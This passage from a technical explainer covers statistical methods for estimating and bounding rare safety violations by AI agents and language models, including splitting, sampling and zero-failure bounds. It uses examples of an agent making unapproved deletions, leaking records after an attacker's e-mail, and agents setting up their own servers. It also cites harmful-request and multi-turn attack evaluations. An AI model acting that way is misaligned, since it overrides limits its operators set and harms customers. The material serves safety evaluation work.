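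Building the proposal usually takes further access to the model. Steering changes the model's hidden states, and Iterative Unalignment trains its parameters. Angell and colleagues also mention, but don't test, using a different prompt to make the model behave badly. The evaluator would then need only the token probabilities under both the original prompt and the new one. As with BOA, an outside evaluator would often need the developer's help to get these for a closed model.

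## Estimating rare violations by splitting runs

Splitting produces more violations than plain sampling without changing the agent. The evaluator pauses a batch of runs partway, copies the ones that seem closest to a violation, drops some of the others, and lets the copies continue independently. Every token still comes from the deployed model, so weighting the runs does not involve the long products of token ratios that make importance sampling unstable on long runs.

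### A small probability as a product of larger ones

Multilevel splitting needs a series of stages on the way to a violation. Let $A_1$ be the event that a run reaches the first stage, $A_2$ the second, and so on, with $A_m$ the violation itself. If no run can reach a stage without passing through the one before, then

$$p=\Pr(A_1)\,\Pr(A_2\mid A_1)\cdots\Pr(A_m\mid A_{m-1}).$$

The evaluator estimates each factor separately. A first batch of runs gives the share that reaches stage one, and the evaluator saves the complete state of each run when it gets there. A second batch starts from those saved states and gives the share that reaches stage two. The product of all the shares is the estimate of $p$.

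Suppose $p$ is 1 in a million and there are six stages, each with a conditional probability of one tenth. With 1,000 partial runs per stage, the estimate of each conditional probability has a relative variance of $0.9/(1{,}000\times0.1)=0.009$. Relative variances of independent factors roughly add up, so the product has a relative variance of 0.054 and a relative error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need $1/(0.054\,p)$, or about 18.5 million runs, to match the relative error that splitting achieves with 6,000 partial runs.

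This calculation describes an ideal case. About 100 of the first 1,000 runs reach stage one, so the second batch consists of roughly ten copies of each of 100 states. If one possible stage-one state is much more dangerous than the rest, the estimate depends heavily on whether the first batch included it. The calculation also assumes that someone has found six suitable stages. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) distinguishes fixed-level splitting, in which the evaluator sets the stages in advance, from adaptive multilevel splitting, which sets each new stage from the scores of the current runs, typically by keeping a fixed fraction of the most advanced runs. Both methods need a score that measures progress towards the violation.

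### Weighted Ensemble sampling

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues applied a more flexible form of splitting to language models. Weighted Ensemble sampling dates from 1996, when physicists used it to simulate how proteins bind to each other. It needs no ordered stages, only some way to sort partial runs into groups. The evaluator starts $N$ runs, gives each a weight of $1/N$, and repeats four steps:

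1. Extend every run to the next checkpoint with the unmodified model.
2. Group the partial runs that seem to have similar prospects of a violation.
3. Copy or drop runs within each group until it has its allotted number. The evaluator draws them with replacement, and a run's chance in each draw is proportional to its weight.
4. Reweight the group by dividing its total weight equally among the runs now in it.

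When all runs have finished, the estimate is the total weight of those that contain a violation.

The simplified agent from the discussion of Markov chains illustrates the effect. From "working", it has a 10% chance of starting to plan an unapproved deletion and otherwise finishes. From "planning", it has a 2% chance of deleting the record at the next step. The table shows the results for 1,000 runs, with the places divided equally between two groups, as Liu and colleagues do.

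| | Finished | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Runs after the first step | 900, each with weight 0.001 | 100, each with weight 0.001 |
| Runs after copying and dropping | 500, each with weight 0.0018 | 500, each with weight 0.0002 |
| Total weight, before and after | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Expected deletions at the next step | 0 | 10, with total weight 0.002 |

Without splitting, the evaluator would expect two deletions at that step, also with a total weight of 0.002. Splitting leaves the expected estimate unchanged but bases it on ten violations instead of two. A better allotment would keep one finished run with weight 0.9 and give the other 999 places to the planning group.

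### Why any grouping is right on average

Let $v_i$ be the probability that partial run $i$ will end in a violation if the agent simply continues. This is the same quantity as $v_W$ and $v_P$ in the Markov chain, but for a real agent it depends on the whole text so far and the state of the environment. Liu and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased by following the weighted sum

$$V=\sum_i w_i v_i .$$

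At the start every $v_i$ equals $p$ and the weights add up to 1, so $V=p$. Extending a run can raise or lower its $v_i$, but the average over everything that could happen next is the old value. Copying and dropping also preserve the average. If a group has total weight $W$ and $n$ places, each place goes to run $i$ with probability $w_i/W$ and carries weight $W/n$, so the group's expected contribution is

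$$n\cdot\frac{W}{n}\sum_i\frac{w_i}{W}\,v_i=\sum_i w_i v_i .$$

At the end, each $v_i$ is 1 or 0 and $V$ is the estimate, so the estimate has mean $p$. The allotment $n$ cancels, and the argument holds for any grouping rule that uses only what has happened so far.

The grouping does affect the variance. Copying and dropping at one checkpoint add

$$\sum_b \frac{W_b^2}{n_b}\,\mathrm{Var}_b(v),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_b(v)$ is the weighted variance of $v$ within group $b$. If all the runs in a group have the same chance of a violation, it doesn't matter which of them survive. But suppose 900 runs look ordinary, and one of them has just read an attacker's e-mail and has a 50% chance of leaking a record. When the evaluator cuts the group to 500, that run has a 57% chance of disappearing. If it survives, each copy counts for 1.8 times its original weight. The estimate is correct on average and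 unreliable in any single test. With poor groups, splitting can need more runs than plain sampling.

The best groups would sort runs by $v$ itself. Yang and colleagues explain that nobody can compute $v$, because that would require adding up the probabilities of all continuations, and even ten tokens from GPT-2 Small allow about $10^{47}$ sequences. Before the first token, $v$ equals $p$, so a program that could calculate $v$ could already calculate $p$, the quantity being estimated. Training a model to predict $v$ requires examples of violations, and ordinary sampling produces only one per $1/p$ runs on average. But the predictions don't have to be accurate to be useful for grouping, as long as they separate runs with very different values of $v$.

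### Results on toxic stories and harmful requests

Liu and colleagues first tested how often a story-writing model with 33 million parameters would continue a given opening into a highly toxic story. They tried several ways of grouping partial stories, including by the toxicity score of the text so far. Another method clustered the model's hidden states early in the story, then switched to the toxicity score at the eighth checkpoint, because an early fragment may show no toxicity yet.

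Liu and colleagues compared these with two methods that modify the model. LMTailRisk is the steering method from the previous section. Twisted SMC, from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), learns a function that rates partial texts by how they are likely to end and uses it to guide generation. They gave every method 14,336 samples per estimate and repeated each one 40 times. The reference probability was $1.24\times10^{-5}$.

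| Method | Mean estimate ($\times10^{-5}$) | Standard deviation ($\times10^{-5}$) | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted SMC | 1.37 | 4.31 | about 0.5 |
| LMTailRisk | 1.67 | 3.72 | about 0.6 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.18 |
| Weighted Ensemble, toxicity score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, hidden states, then score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.16 |

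The gain is the number of ordinary samples that would give the same variance, divided by the number used. Liu and colleagues don't report a gain for the first two methods, but the same formula gives it from their standard deviations. Only the groups based on hidden states beat ordinary sampling, and the best of them needed about half as many samples for the same variance. Other choices of hidden state gave gains of 2.02 and 1.01.

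A gain of two is modest for an event this rare. With 14,336 samples, plain sampling would have a relative error of about 240%, and the best Weighted Ensemble version had about 160%. The paper's headline relative errors of 4.2% for this version and 1.0% for another are much smaller because they describe the average of all 40 estimates. Even that average has a standard error of about 25%, and the reference value comes from only 13 toxic stories among a million. The differences between the methods' average estimates could therefore easily be due to chance.

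Grouping by toxicity alone failed, although its effective sample size looked good. About 97% of the final stories were toxic, and the effective sample size was 751, almost the same as the best version's 752, but the variance was nearly six times as large. Presumably many of the toxic stories continued the same few openings, and the effective sample size treats such stories as independent. Repeating the whole procedure several times and comparing the results is a more reliable check.

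The second test gave Llama-3.1-8B harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with 1,024 samples per estimate and five repetitions. The table shows the estimated percentage of harmful answers.

| Method | Disinformation | Hate or harassment | Illegal goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (10,000 ordinary samples) | 2.59% | 3.79% | 0.25% |
| Twisted SMC | 1.18% | 0.79% | 0% |
| LMTailRisk | 1.79% | 2.13% | 0.57% |
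| Weighted Ensemble, harm score only | 1.77% | 2.06% | 0.40% |
| Weighted Ensemble, hidden states, then score | 2.23% | 3.19% | 0.31% |

The version with hidden states came closest in all three categories, but most of these events are common enough to count directly. For disinformation, the standard deviation of this version's estimates was 0.52 percentage points, compared with about 0.50 for 1,024 ordinary samples. For illegal goods, it may need fewer samples than ordinary sampling, because the spread of its estimates was less than half as large, though five repetitions are too few to be sure.

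Weighted Ensemble's advantage was clearest when Liu and colleagues changed the definition of harm after sampling. They lowered the toxicity threshold and reused their samples. Twisted SMC then gave $1.13\times10^{-4}$ against a reference of $2.89\times10^{-4}$, an underestimate much like LMTailRisk's, while Weighted Ensemble gave $2.85\times10^{-4}$ with hidden-state groups and $3.30\times10^{-4}$ with toxicity groups. The weighted samples represent the unmodified model's whole output, so an evaluator can apply any new definition of harm to them and still get an unbiased estimate.

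This was a favourable case, because mildly toxic stories resemble the highly toxic ones that the groups were designed to reach. If the shop grouped its runs by closeness to an unapproved deletion and later reused them to estimate record leaks, the estimate would still be unbiased, but it could easily be noisier than one from ordinary runs.

### Splitting over random inputs

All the estimates so far fix the input and treat the model's output as random. Earlier work instead draws the input at random and uses a model that always picks its top token. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton set out the problem of low probability estimation, which is to estimate how likely such a model is to produce a particular output when its inputs come from a formally specified distribution. They tested models of one, two and four layers on eight artificial distributions,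 such as random hexadecimal characters or shuffled English words, and chose output tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could call the model 65,536 times. The reference values came from about 4.3 billion samples per distribution.

Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with a method they called activation extrapolation. The best version of extrapolation takes the model's final hidden state for each of $n$ random inputs, splits it into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This gives $n^2$ artificial states, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token. Importance sampling was more accurate, but it has to find an input that causes the output, while extrapolation can give an estimate without one.

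*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies multilevel splitting to the same hidden states. The target token's margin, its score minus the highest score of any other token, measures how close a state is to producing it. The method fits a distribution to the hidden states of ordinary inputs and draws a population from it. It then repeatedly discards the states with the lowest margins, copies the survivors, and moves each copy by small random steps, rejecting any step that takes the margin below the current cutoff. When the cutoff reaches zero, the target token is the model's top choice, and the estimate is the product of the shares of states that survived each round.

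The margin provides the graded score that tool calls lack, and hidden states, unlike text, can change gradually. But the method estimates a probability under the fitted distribution, and some of the extreme states it reaches may not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu report that on some inputs the estimates were far too low because the fitted distribution had the wrong tails. Their tests used only Wu and Hilton's small models, independent input tokens and single output tokens.

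In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) split over prompts without needing access to the tested model's internals. Their program turns a short list of random numbers into a prompt, sends it to the model, and scores the answer by its length or by how much it repeats itself. It then makes small changes to the numbers behind the highest-scoring prompts. The method worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 queries, because every answer can be scored by length. The estimated probabilities apply to these artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as deployment rates.

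### Scoring estimates of zero

To compare such methods on events with known probabilities, researchers need a measure of error that treats very small numbers sensibly. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1.$$

The loss depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability, so a tenfold error counts the same at 1 in a billion as at 1 in 100,000. It is also a proper scoring rule, so reporting one's honest best estimate minimises the expected loss. But it penalises a tenfold underestimate 4.8 times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate, and is infinite for an estimate of zero, which many methods often return. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them. Fitting that curve requires the true probabilities, which are unknown in a real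 evaluation.

Parulekar and Liu's alternative lets the evaluator choose the balance:

$$B(p,\hat p)=\int_{p}^{\hat p}(t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt .$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At $\alpha=1.5$, an overestimate and an underestimate by the same factor give about the same loss, and a larger $\alpha$ penalizes underestimates more. With $\alpha=2$ and $\varepsilon=0$, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss. Multiplying each loss by $p^{\alpha-2}$ allows averaging over events of different rarity. After this scaling, with $\alpha=1.5$ and the paper's value of $\varepsilon$, a tenfold error gives a loss of about 3, and an estimate of zero for a 1-in-a-billion event gives a loss of about 30.

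The choice of $\alpha$ changed which method did better. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, splitting beat Wu and Hilton's extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with it on the two-layer model. With $\alpha=2$, extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate. A safety evaluator may well prefer that bias, but should fix $\alpha$ before seeing the results. The reference values for the rarest events are also unreliable. At a probability of 1 in a billion, 4.3 billion samples contain about four occurrences, which gives a relative error of 48%.

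### Copying the shop's agent

A tool call is a natural place to split a run of the shop's agent, because the model has finished writing and the environment is about to change or has just changed. Each copy of the run needs the agent's full input so far, its own database, mailbox and payment ledger, and the conversation of any model that plays the customer. It also needs fresh random numbers, or all the copies will do the same thing.

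Engineers have recently found ways to make such copies with little overhead, mostly to train agents or to let them backtrack. *DeltaBox* (2026) saves a sandbox while the agent waits for the model's reply and can restore it within milliseconds. *SPROUT* (2026) saves the disk after every turn together with the matching text. It forbids background processes, so it has no running programs to save. *Planarian* (2026) saves running processes too, but its snapshots cover only the sandbox. If the agent has sent a request to a real payment provider, restoring a snapshot leaves the provider's records unchanged, and two copies of the run will interfere with each other. The shop would need a simulated provider that it can copy.

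Some systems repeat the recorded commands from the start instead of storing snapshots. *MiRL* (2026) notes that the same command can give different output depending on the time, the network or chance. If the output differs, the evaluator has a different partial run from the one that was assigned the weight. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) checks for such mismatches and discards the affected runs. Discarding runs could bias a probability estimate, for example if a slow network made both mismatches and violations more likely.

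Random tool results are not in themselves a problem for splitting. We don't need to know their probabilities, as long as each copied run draws new results in the same way as the original run.

### Violations with and without warning

A stage is useful if few runs reach it and reaching it makes a violation much more likely. For the refund limit, the stages can be increasing totals refunded without approval. For the deletion rule, a stage might be the agent announcing that it will delete a record before the supervisor has replied. Suppose 1 run in 100 gets that far, and 1 in 100 of those goes on to delete. With 1,000 partial runs at each stage, the estimate of 1 in 10,000 has a relative error of about 44%. Plain sampling would need about 50,000 runs to match that. A judge can decide which runs have reached the stage, and in Weighted Ensemble sampling its mistakes make the estimate noisier but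 not biased.

Splitting runs doesn't help with violations that come without warning. For example, the agent may handle a case correctly for 20 steps and then put the wrong customer's address in an e-mail. If nothing earlier made this more likely, every paused run has the same $v$, and copying some of them only increases the variance, because it makes the weights unequal. With the weights from the table of 1,000 runs, the variance would be 64% higher than with plain sampling. If the model's developer provides token probabilities, the evaluator could instead pause when the agent writes the address and read the probability of each wrong address from the model.

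A violation can also follow a path that the stages don't cover. If the favoured group takes half the places, the other 500 runs represent all the ordinary-looking behaviour. A leak with a probability of 1 in 20,000 has only a 2.5% chance of appearing among them, so most tests will miss it. As with importance sampling, the estimate is rarely far too high but can easily be far too low.

How well these methods work for agents is unknown. No experiment published in 2026 appears to have used splitting to estimate a violation probability for an agent that calls tools over several steps. *Executable Prefix Values* uses a similar technique, restoring saved environments and measuring how often fresh continuations succeed. It needs 331 continuations on average to trace how the chance of success changes over one run. But it studies task success, which is common, and measuring a violation chance of 1%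 or less at each step would take far more continuations.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is closer in subject. It estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B gives a harmful answer at five different turns of 20-turn attacks by another model, using the hidden states of a safety classifier as the score. The estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, well within the references' uncertainty of about 28%. The test was easier than estimating a rare event directly, because the attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time. The event became rare only because the researchers multiplied these rates by an assumed share of attackers among users, such as 1 in 1,000.

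They also corrected the estimate using the ratio of the classifier score's precision to its recall, measured on labelled conversations. That ratio equals the true rate of harmful answers divided by the rate of high scores, so the labelled data already contained most of the information needed for the estimate. When they applied the correction from one type of attack to another, the error rose to about 42%, then fell to 2.9% after they measured the ratio again.

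## What a test record without violations shows

Evaluators often have only a record of ordinary runs with no violations. Plain Monte Carlo then estimates the violation probability as zero, which is probably too low. It is more useful to calculate an upper bound, the largest violation probability still plausible given the record.

### The zero-failure bound and the rule of three

By the exposure formula, $n$ independent runs are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound $p_U$ is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

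$$(1-p_U)^n=0.05,\qquad p_U=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It works because $\ln 20$ is about 3.0 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small.

| Upper bound at 95% confidence | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

The 95% confidence level describes the method, not this particular agent. Whatever an agent's true violation probability, the method has at most a 5% chance of giving a bound below it. The bound is an upper limit on that probability, not an estimate of it. An agent that violates the invariant once in 300 runs on average has a 37% chance of completing 300 runs without a violation.

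A similar bound exists for records that contain violations. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test control policies whose internals the evaluator can't inspect. If $k$ runs contain violations, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the value of $p$ that gives a 5% chance of $k$ or fewer such runs. One violation in 300 runs raises the bound from 1.0% to 1.6%, and the evaluator needs 473 runs in total, with no more violations, to bring it back below 1%. *CORE-RL* also counts a run as a failure if the policy doesn't finish its task, so a policy can't pass by stopping early.

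### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for topical acne treatments. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. The system then prescribes on its own for 500 patients, and a physician reviews its decisions daily afterwards. In the last stage, physicians review only a weekly sample.

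Suppose the physicians review one prescription for each of the 500 patients and find no errors. The upper bound on the error rate is then about 0.6%, which would allow about 600 wrong prescriptions among 100,000 patients. The bound assumes that the physicians notice every error. If they notice only half, it doubles to about 1.2%.

The reviewers also have to decide in advance what counts as an error. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. If they disagreed with even 1%, the chance of 500 reviews without a disagreement would be 0.7%. A record without errors is therefore likely only if "error" means something more serious than a disagreement.

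A bound of 0.6% may be acceptable for acne creams but would be far too weak for a drug that can kill. The company states that its system can choose only from preapproved treatments, so some of the worst errors may be impossible for the same reason that the shop's payment tool can't exceed its limit.

An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI system renew existing prescriptions. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore, reports that a physician verifies the first 250 renewals in each drug class and that reviewers then sample about 10%. After 250 reviews without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate for one class is 1.2%. Reducing it to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such reviews, or roughly 300,000 renewals at that sampling rate.

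### Fixing a failure and restarting the count

Suppose the shop's agent wrongly deletes a record on run 200, and the engineers rewrite its instructions. The count of clean runs has to restart at zero, because the earlier 199 came from a different agent and a change that prevents one violation can cause another. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires a signed, written amendment for any change to the pilot's methods and safety protocol. Reviewers could restart the count on the date of such an amendment.

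Restarting does not solve the problem if the team can try as often as it likes. Suppose the fixes do nothing and the violation probability stays at 1%. Any one set of 300 runs has a 4.9% chance of being clean. But a team that restarts after every violation will eventually get 300 clean runs in a row, after about 1,940 runs on average, and will then report a bound slightly below the true value.

One remedy is to divide the permitted chance of error among the versions. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) does this when certifying several configurations of a system that filters a model's output. The shop could allow a 2.5% chance of a false pass for the first version of its agent and halve that allowance for each later version. The first three versions would then need 368, 437 and 505 clean runs to show a violation probability below 1%. The total chance of a false pass stays below 5% however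 many versions the team tries. Each version also needs newly drawn tasks, or the engineers may fix only the cases they know are in the test.

### Stopping when the record looks good

If the first violation ends the test, an evaluator may check a clean record as often as they like. An agent with a violation probability of 1% can pass only by completing the first 299 runs without a violation, and checking the results along the way doesn't change its chance of doing so.

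The test becomes unreliable if a violation only prolongs it. Suppose the evaluator recalculates the Clopper–Pearson bound after every run and stops as soon as the bound falls below 1%. The table shows how often an agent with a true violation probability of exactly 1% would pass.

| Runs completed | Violations allowed | Chance of having passed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 7.6% |
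| 628 | 2 | 9.3% |

This agent would eventually pass if there were no limit on the number of runs. The evaluator can avoid this by fixing the number of runs in advance or by calculating the error rate of the whole procedure, including every point at which testing could stop.

### Dividing a violation into stages

Most evaluators can't collect three million clean runs. If a violation requires an intermediate step, they can test the stages before and after that step separately, as in multilevel splitting. Suppose the shop changes its deletion tool so that the agent must file a deletion request and then confirm it in a second call. Let $p_1$ be the chance that a run files a request without approval, and $p_2$ the chance that the agent then confirms it. The violation probability is $p_1p_2$.

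Bounding each of these probabilities at 1 in 1,000 with 97.5% confidence takes $\ln 40/0.001$, or about 3,700, clean runs. The chance that at least one of the two bounds is false is at most 5%, so together they bound the violation probability at one in a million with 95% confidence. This takes about 7,400 runs in total instead of 3 million.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, prove a result that reduces the cost further by considering both stages together. If $p_1p_2$ is above one in a million, $p_1+p_2$ must be above 0.002. The chance that 1,500 runs at each stage are all clean is then at most about $e^{-1{,}500\times0.002}$, or 5%. With more stages, the number of runs needed falls steeply:

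| Stages | Clean runs per stage | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 3 million | about 3 million |
| 2 | 1,498 | 2,996 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 |
| 6 | 5 | 30 |

Thirty runs without a violation are weak evidence for a claim of one in a million. Nearly all the support for that claim comes from the assumptions behind the multiplication.

One assumption is that the agent cannot bypass a checkpoint. The shop can prove this from the deletion tool's code if the agent has no other way to delete a record. If the stages are only things the model usually does, such as announcing a deletion before carrying it out, the agent may skip them.

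The evaluator also has to start the second-stage tests from states that would occur in real runs. But if none of the 1,500 first-stage runs produced such a state, the evaluator has to construct one. An agent that finds an invented deletion request in its history may behave differently from one that decided to file the request itself.

Collecting a real starting state for each continuation removes the saving. Suppose 1% of runs produce an unapproved request. After 10,000 runs, the evaluator has about 100 real starting states and can bound $p_1$ at about 1.2%. Bounding the product at one in a million then takes about 45,000 continuations without a violation. Collecting a separate starting state for each would take about 4.5 million runs from the start, more than the direct test needs. Copying the 100 states takes fewer runs but, as in splitting, may miss a rare, dangerous kind of request.

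### Clean records and repeated attempts

The table of stages covers an agent that passes through the stages once. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask what a test record without violations shows about an agent that can try repeatedly. They study dangerous tasks, such as an agent setting up its own servers, with $k$ stages in a fixed order. The evaluator tests each stage from a prepared state, and the agent may later make $B$ attempts, each at a single stage.

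The answer depends on how much progress a failed attempt erases. Some stages may save progress, which divides the task into $a$ segments, and a failure returns the agent to the start of its current segment. If $p_i$ is the chance of success at stage $i$, the theorem states that

$$\Pr(\text{task completed within } B \text{ attempts})\;\le\;\binom{B-k+a}{a}\prod_{i=1}^{k}p_i .$$

To complete a segment, the agent must pass all its stages in a row. The binomial coefficient counts the combinations of times at which these successful sequences could end. Each combination has a probability of at most $\prod p_i$, and adding up these probabilities gives the bound. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, $a=1$ and the coefficient is $B-k+1$. If the agent keeps every stage it has passed, $a=k$ and the coefficient is $\binom{B}{k}$, which grows much faster.

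The theorem allows the agent to adapt and remember, under three conditions:

- The agent can't skip a stage, take another route, or keep progress that the model treats as lost.
- Every attempt counts towards $B$.
- After any possible history, the chance of success at the next attempt is no higher than the chance measured in the test.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. It fails if the agent learns from its mistakes, or if states reached in deployment are easier than the prepared ones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the link between the test and deployment the transport assumption and say that the test does not check it. They also cite a 2024 study by Højmark and colleagues, which found that estimates from separate stages can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

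A reanalysis of a published evaluation by Phuong and colleagues (2024) used the existing results, without running any new agents. In a task with four stages, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at every stage. Phuong and colleagues reported an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance that one complete trial succeeds. The reanalysis estimates how many attempts the agent could make with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task stays within 1%.

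| Effect of a failed attempt | Attempts covered | Method |
|---|---|---|
| The agent returns to the beginning | 169 | The theorem |
| The agent returns to the beginning | 185 | Computer-assisted calculation |
| The agent keeps all its progress | 10 | Exact calculation |

For the first row, if all four stages are equally hard, 40 clean runs bound each stage's chance of success at $1-40^{-1/40}$, or 8.8%. The theorem then gives $(B-3)\times0.0881^4\le0.01$, which holds up to $B=169$. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that unequal stages can't give a larger product.

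The paper also calculates how many clean runs an evaluator needs for a given number of attempts, $B$. To show that the chance of completing a four-stage task is at most 1 in 10,000 across a million attempts, the evaluator needs about 1,200 clean runs if failures erase all progress and about 16 million if they erase none. Many software agents can save files and notes between attempts, so the larger number may often apply. When the task is unlikely to be completed within $B$ attempts and failures erase all progress, the evaluator needs the fewest runs if they are divided almost equally among the stages.

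### Lower bounds on harm

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates lower bounds on the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. A lower bound can support a decision not to deploy the model, whereas an upper bound can support a decision to deploy it.

Like BOA, their method searches the tree of possible answers, here with one token per branch. It adds up the probabilities of the distinct harmful answers it finds, and the total can't exceed the true probability of a harmful answer. This lower bound always holds, whereas a statistical bound might have a 5% chance of being wrong. The method also requires that a harmful partial answer stays harmful whatever follows, as with any safety property, so the search can stop there and count the probability of every continuation.

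Nazeri and colleagues guide the search with a direction that separates the model's hidden states for 64 harmful answers from those for 64 harmless ones. They repeatedly expand the partial answer that scores best on a combination of its probability and its hidden states' similarity to this direction. A poor direction makes the search less efficient but can't make the bound false.

They compared the search with ordinary sampling, with each method generating 1,000 tokens. The table shows results at temperature 1.0, with the 20 most likely tokens considered at each step.

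| Request | Model | Harmful answers in ordinary samples | Upper bound from sampling | Lower bound from search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients of an explosive, for a stated peaceful use | Phi-4 | None | 28.4% | $3.1\times10^{-14}$ |
| Ingredients of an explosive, for a bomb | Llama 3.2 3B | None | 5.2% | $4.1\times10^{-7}$ |
| Software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | Llama 3.2 3B | None | 9.2% | $4.3\times10^{-8}$ |
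| Ways to rob a bank | Llama 3.2 3B | None | 11.9% | $1.8\times10^{-8}$ |

The upper bounds are high because 1,000 tokens make only about 11 to 70 answers in these four tests. They are slightly higher than the rule of three would give because Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided 95% interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side. The comparison also seems to favour the search, because each expansion counts as one token in the budget, but scoring the 20 new branches appears to require running the model on each of them.

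The highest lower bound in the paper, 1.3 in a million, came from the bank robbery request at a lower temperature. It would be enough to show that the model fails a requirement of 1 in 10 million. It isn't enough to show whether the model meets a requirement of 1 in 1,000, because the upper bound for the same test was 10%, about 75,000 times higher. Some other lower bounds were as small as $4\times10^{-34}$, which adds almost nothing to the fact that ordinary sampling can produce nearly any answer.

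The bounds also depend on the check for harm. In the first three tests, an answer counted as harmful if it contained a listed word, even when the model was warning against what the word named. The search works better with an exact check, such as whether the shop's agent calls the deletion tool. For a whole agent run, though, the evaluator would have to hold tool results and customer replies fixed, as BOA does.

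### Adding prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before testing it. They may have read its code, proved some of its properties or used an earlier version for years. The zero-failure bound does not account for this evidence. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that testing alone could not demonstrate the extremely low failure rates required of some safety-critical software, and software reliability researchers have since looked for ways to combine tests with other evidence.

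Bayesian methods start from a prior, a distribution that describes what the evaluator believes before the test about $p$, the probability of a violation on each run. If every value of $p$ is equally likely under the prior, the 95% upper bound on $p$ after $n$ clean runs is $1-0.05^{1/(n+1)}$, almost the same as the frequentist bound. After 300 clean runs, this evaluator should give the next 300 only about a 50% chance of all being clean.

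A more informative prior can reduce the testing needed, but few people can justify a complete distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Littlewood and others developed, asks for less. Suppose the evaluator states only that $p$ is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $\theta$. The method then assumes the least favourable prior that fits this statement. For a claim that $p$ is at most $b$, where $b$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, this prior puts probability $\theta$ on $p=\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $b$. After $n$ clean runs,

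$$\Pr(p\le b\mid n\text{ clean runs})\;\ge\;\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

Suppose the shop wants to be 95% sure that $p$ is at most 1 in 10,000. The number of clean runs it needs depends on how confident it was beforehand that $p$ is at most one in a million:

| Prior confidence | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 52,000 |
| 50% | about 30,000 |
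| 90% | about 7,500 |
| 95% | none |

Critics object that the prior determines the conclusion, and the last row shows that it can, since a team that starts out 95% sure doesn't need to test at all. Defenders can reply that the method at least makes the assumption visible, so others can dispute it or repeat the calculation with a lower $\theta$. They can also argue that ignoring a sound proof would be unreasonable.

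Both arguments have some force, and which matters more depends on where $\theta$ comes from. For the refund limit, $\theta$ can be based on the payment tool's code and on how often similar proofs have contained mistakes. For a new model's tendency to leak records, there is little comparable experience, so a prior confidence of 90% would be hard to defend.

### Failures that runs share

All these bounds assume that one clean run doesn't make the next more likely to be clean. To meet this assumption, GS and colleagues reset the simulator before each run and draw a new starting state and new disturbances. Evaluations of language model agents can easily break it. Suppose 300 runs consist of 30 randomly chosen tasks repeated ten times each, and the agent either always or never fails on a given task. The repeats then add no information, so the bound is 9.5%, as it would be for 30 runs, instead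 of 1%.

Runs can also share conditions that a reset doesn't change. If the shop makes 3 million test runs in one day, they all use the same model version and payment provider, and share any other conditions specific to that day. Those runs can't show what happens when the provider changes the format of its replies. To learn about conditions that vary from day to day, the shop has to count days rather than runs. About 300 days without a violation, if they are independent, would put an upper bound of 1% on the share of days with one.

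All copies of a model have the same parameters, so they share its weaknesses. If 10,000 copies of the shop's agent are running when a new kind of fraudulent e-mail appears, all of them may fall for it in the same hour.

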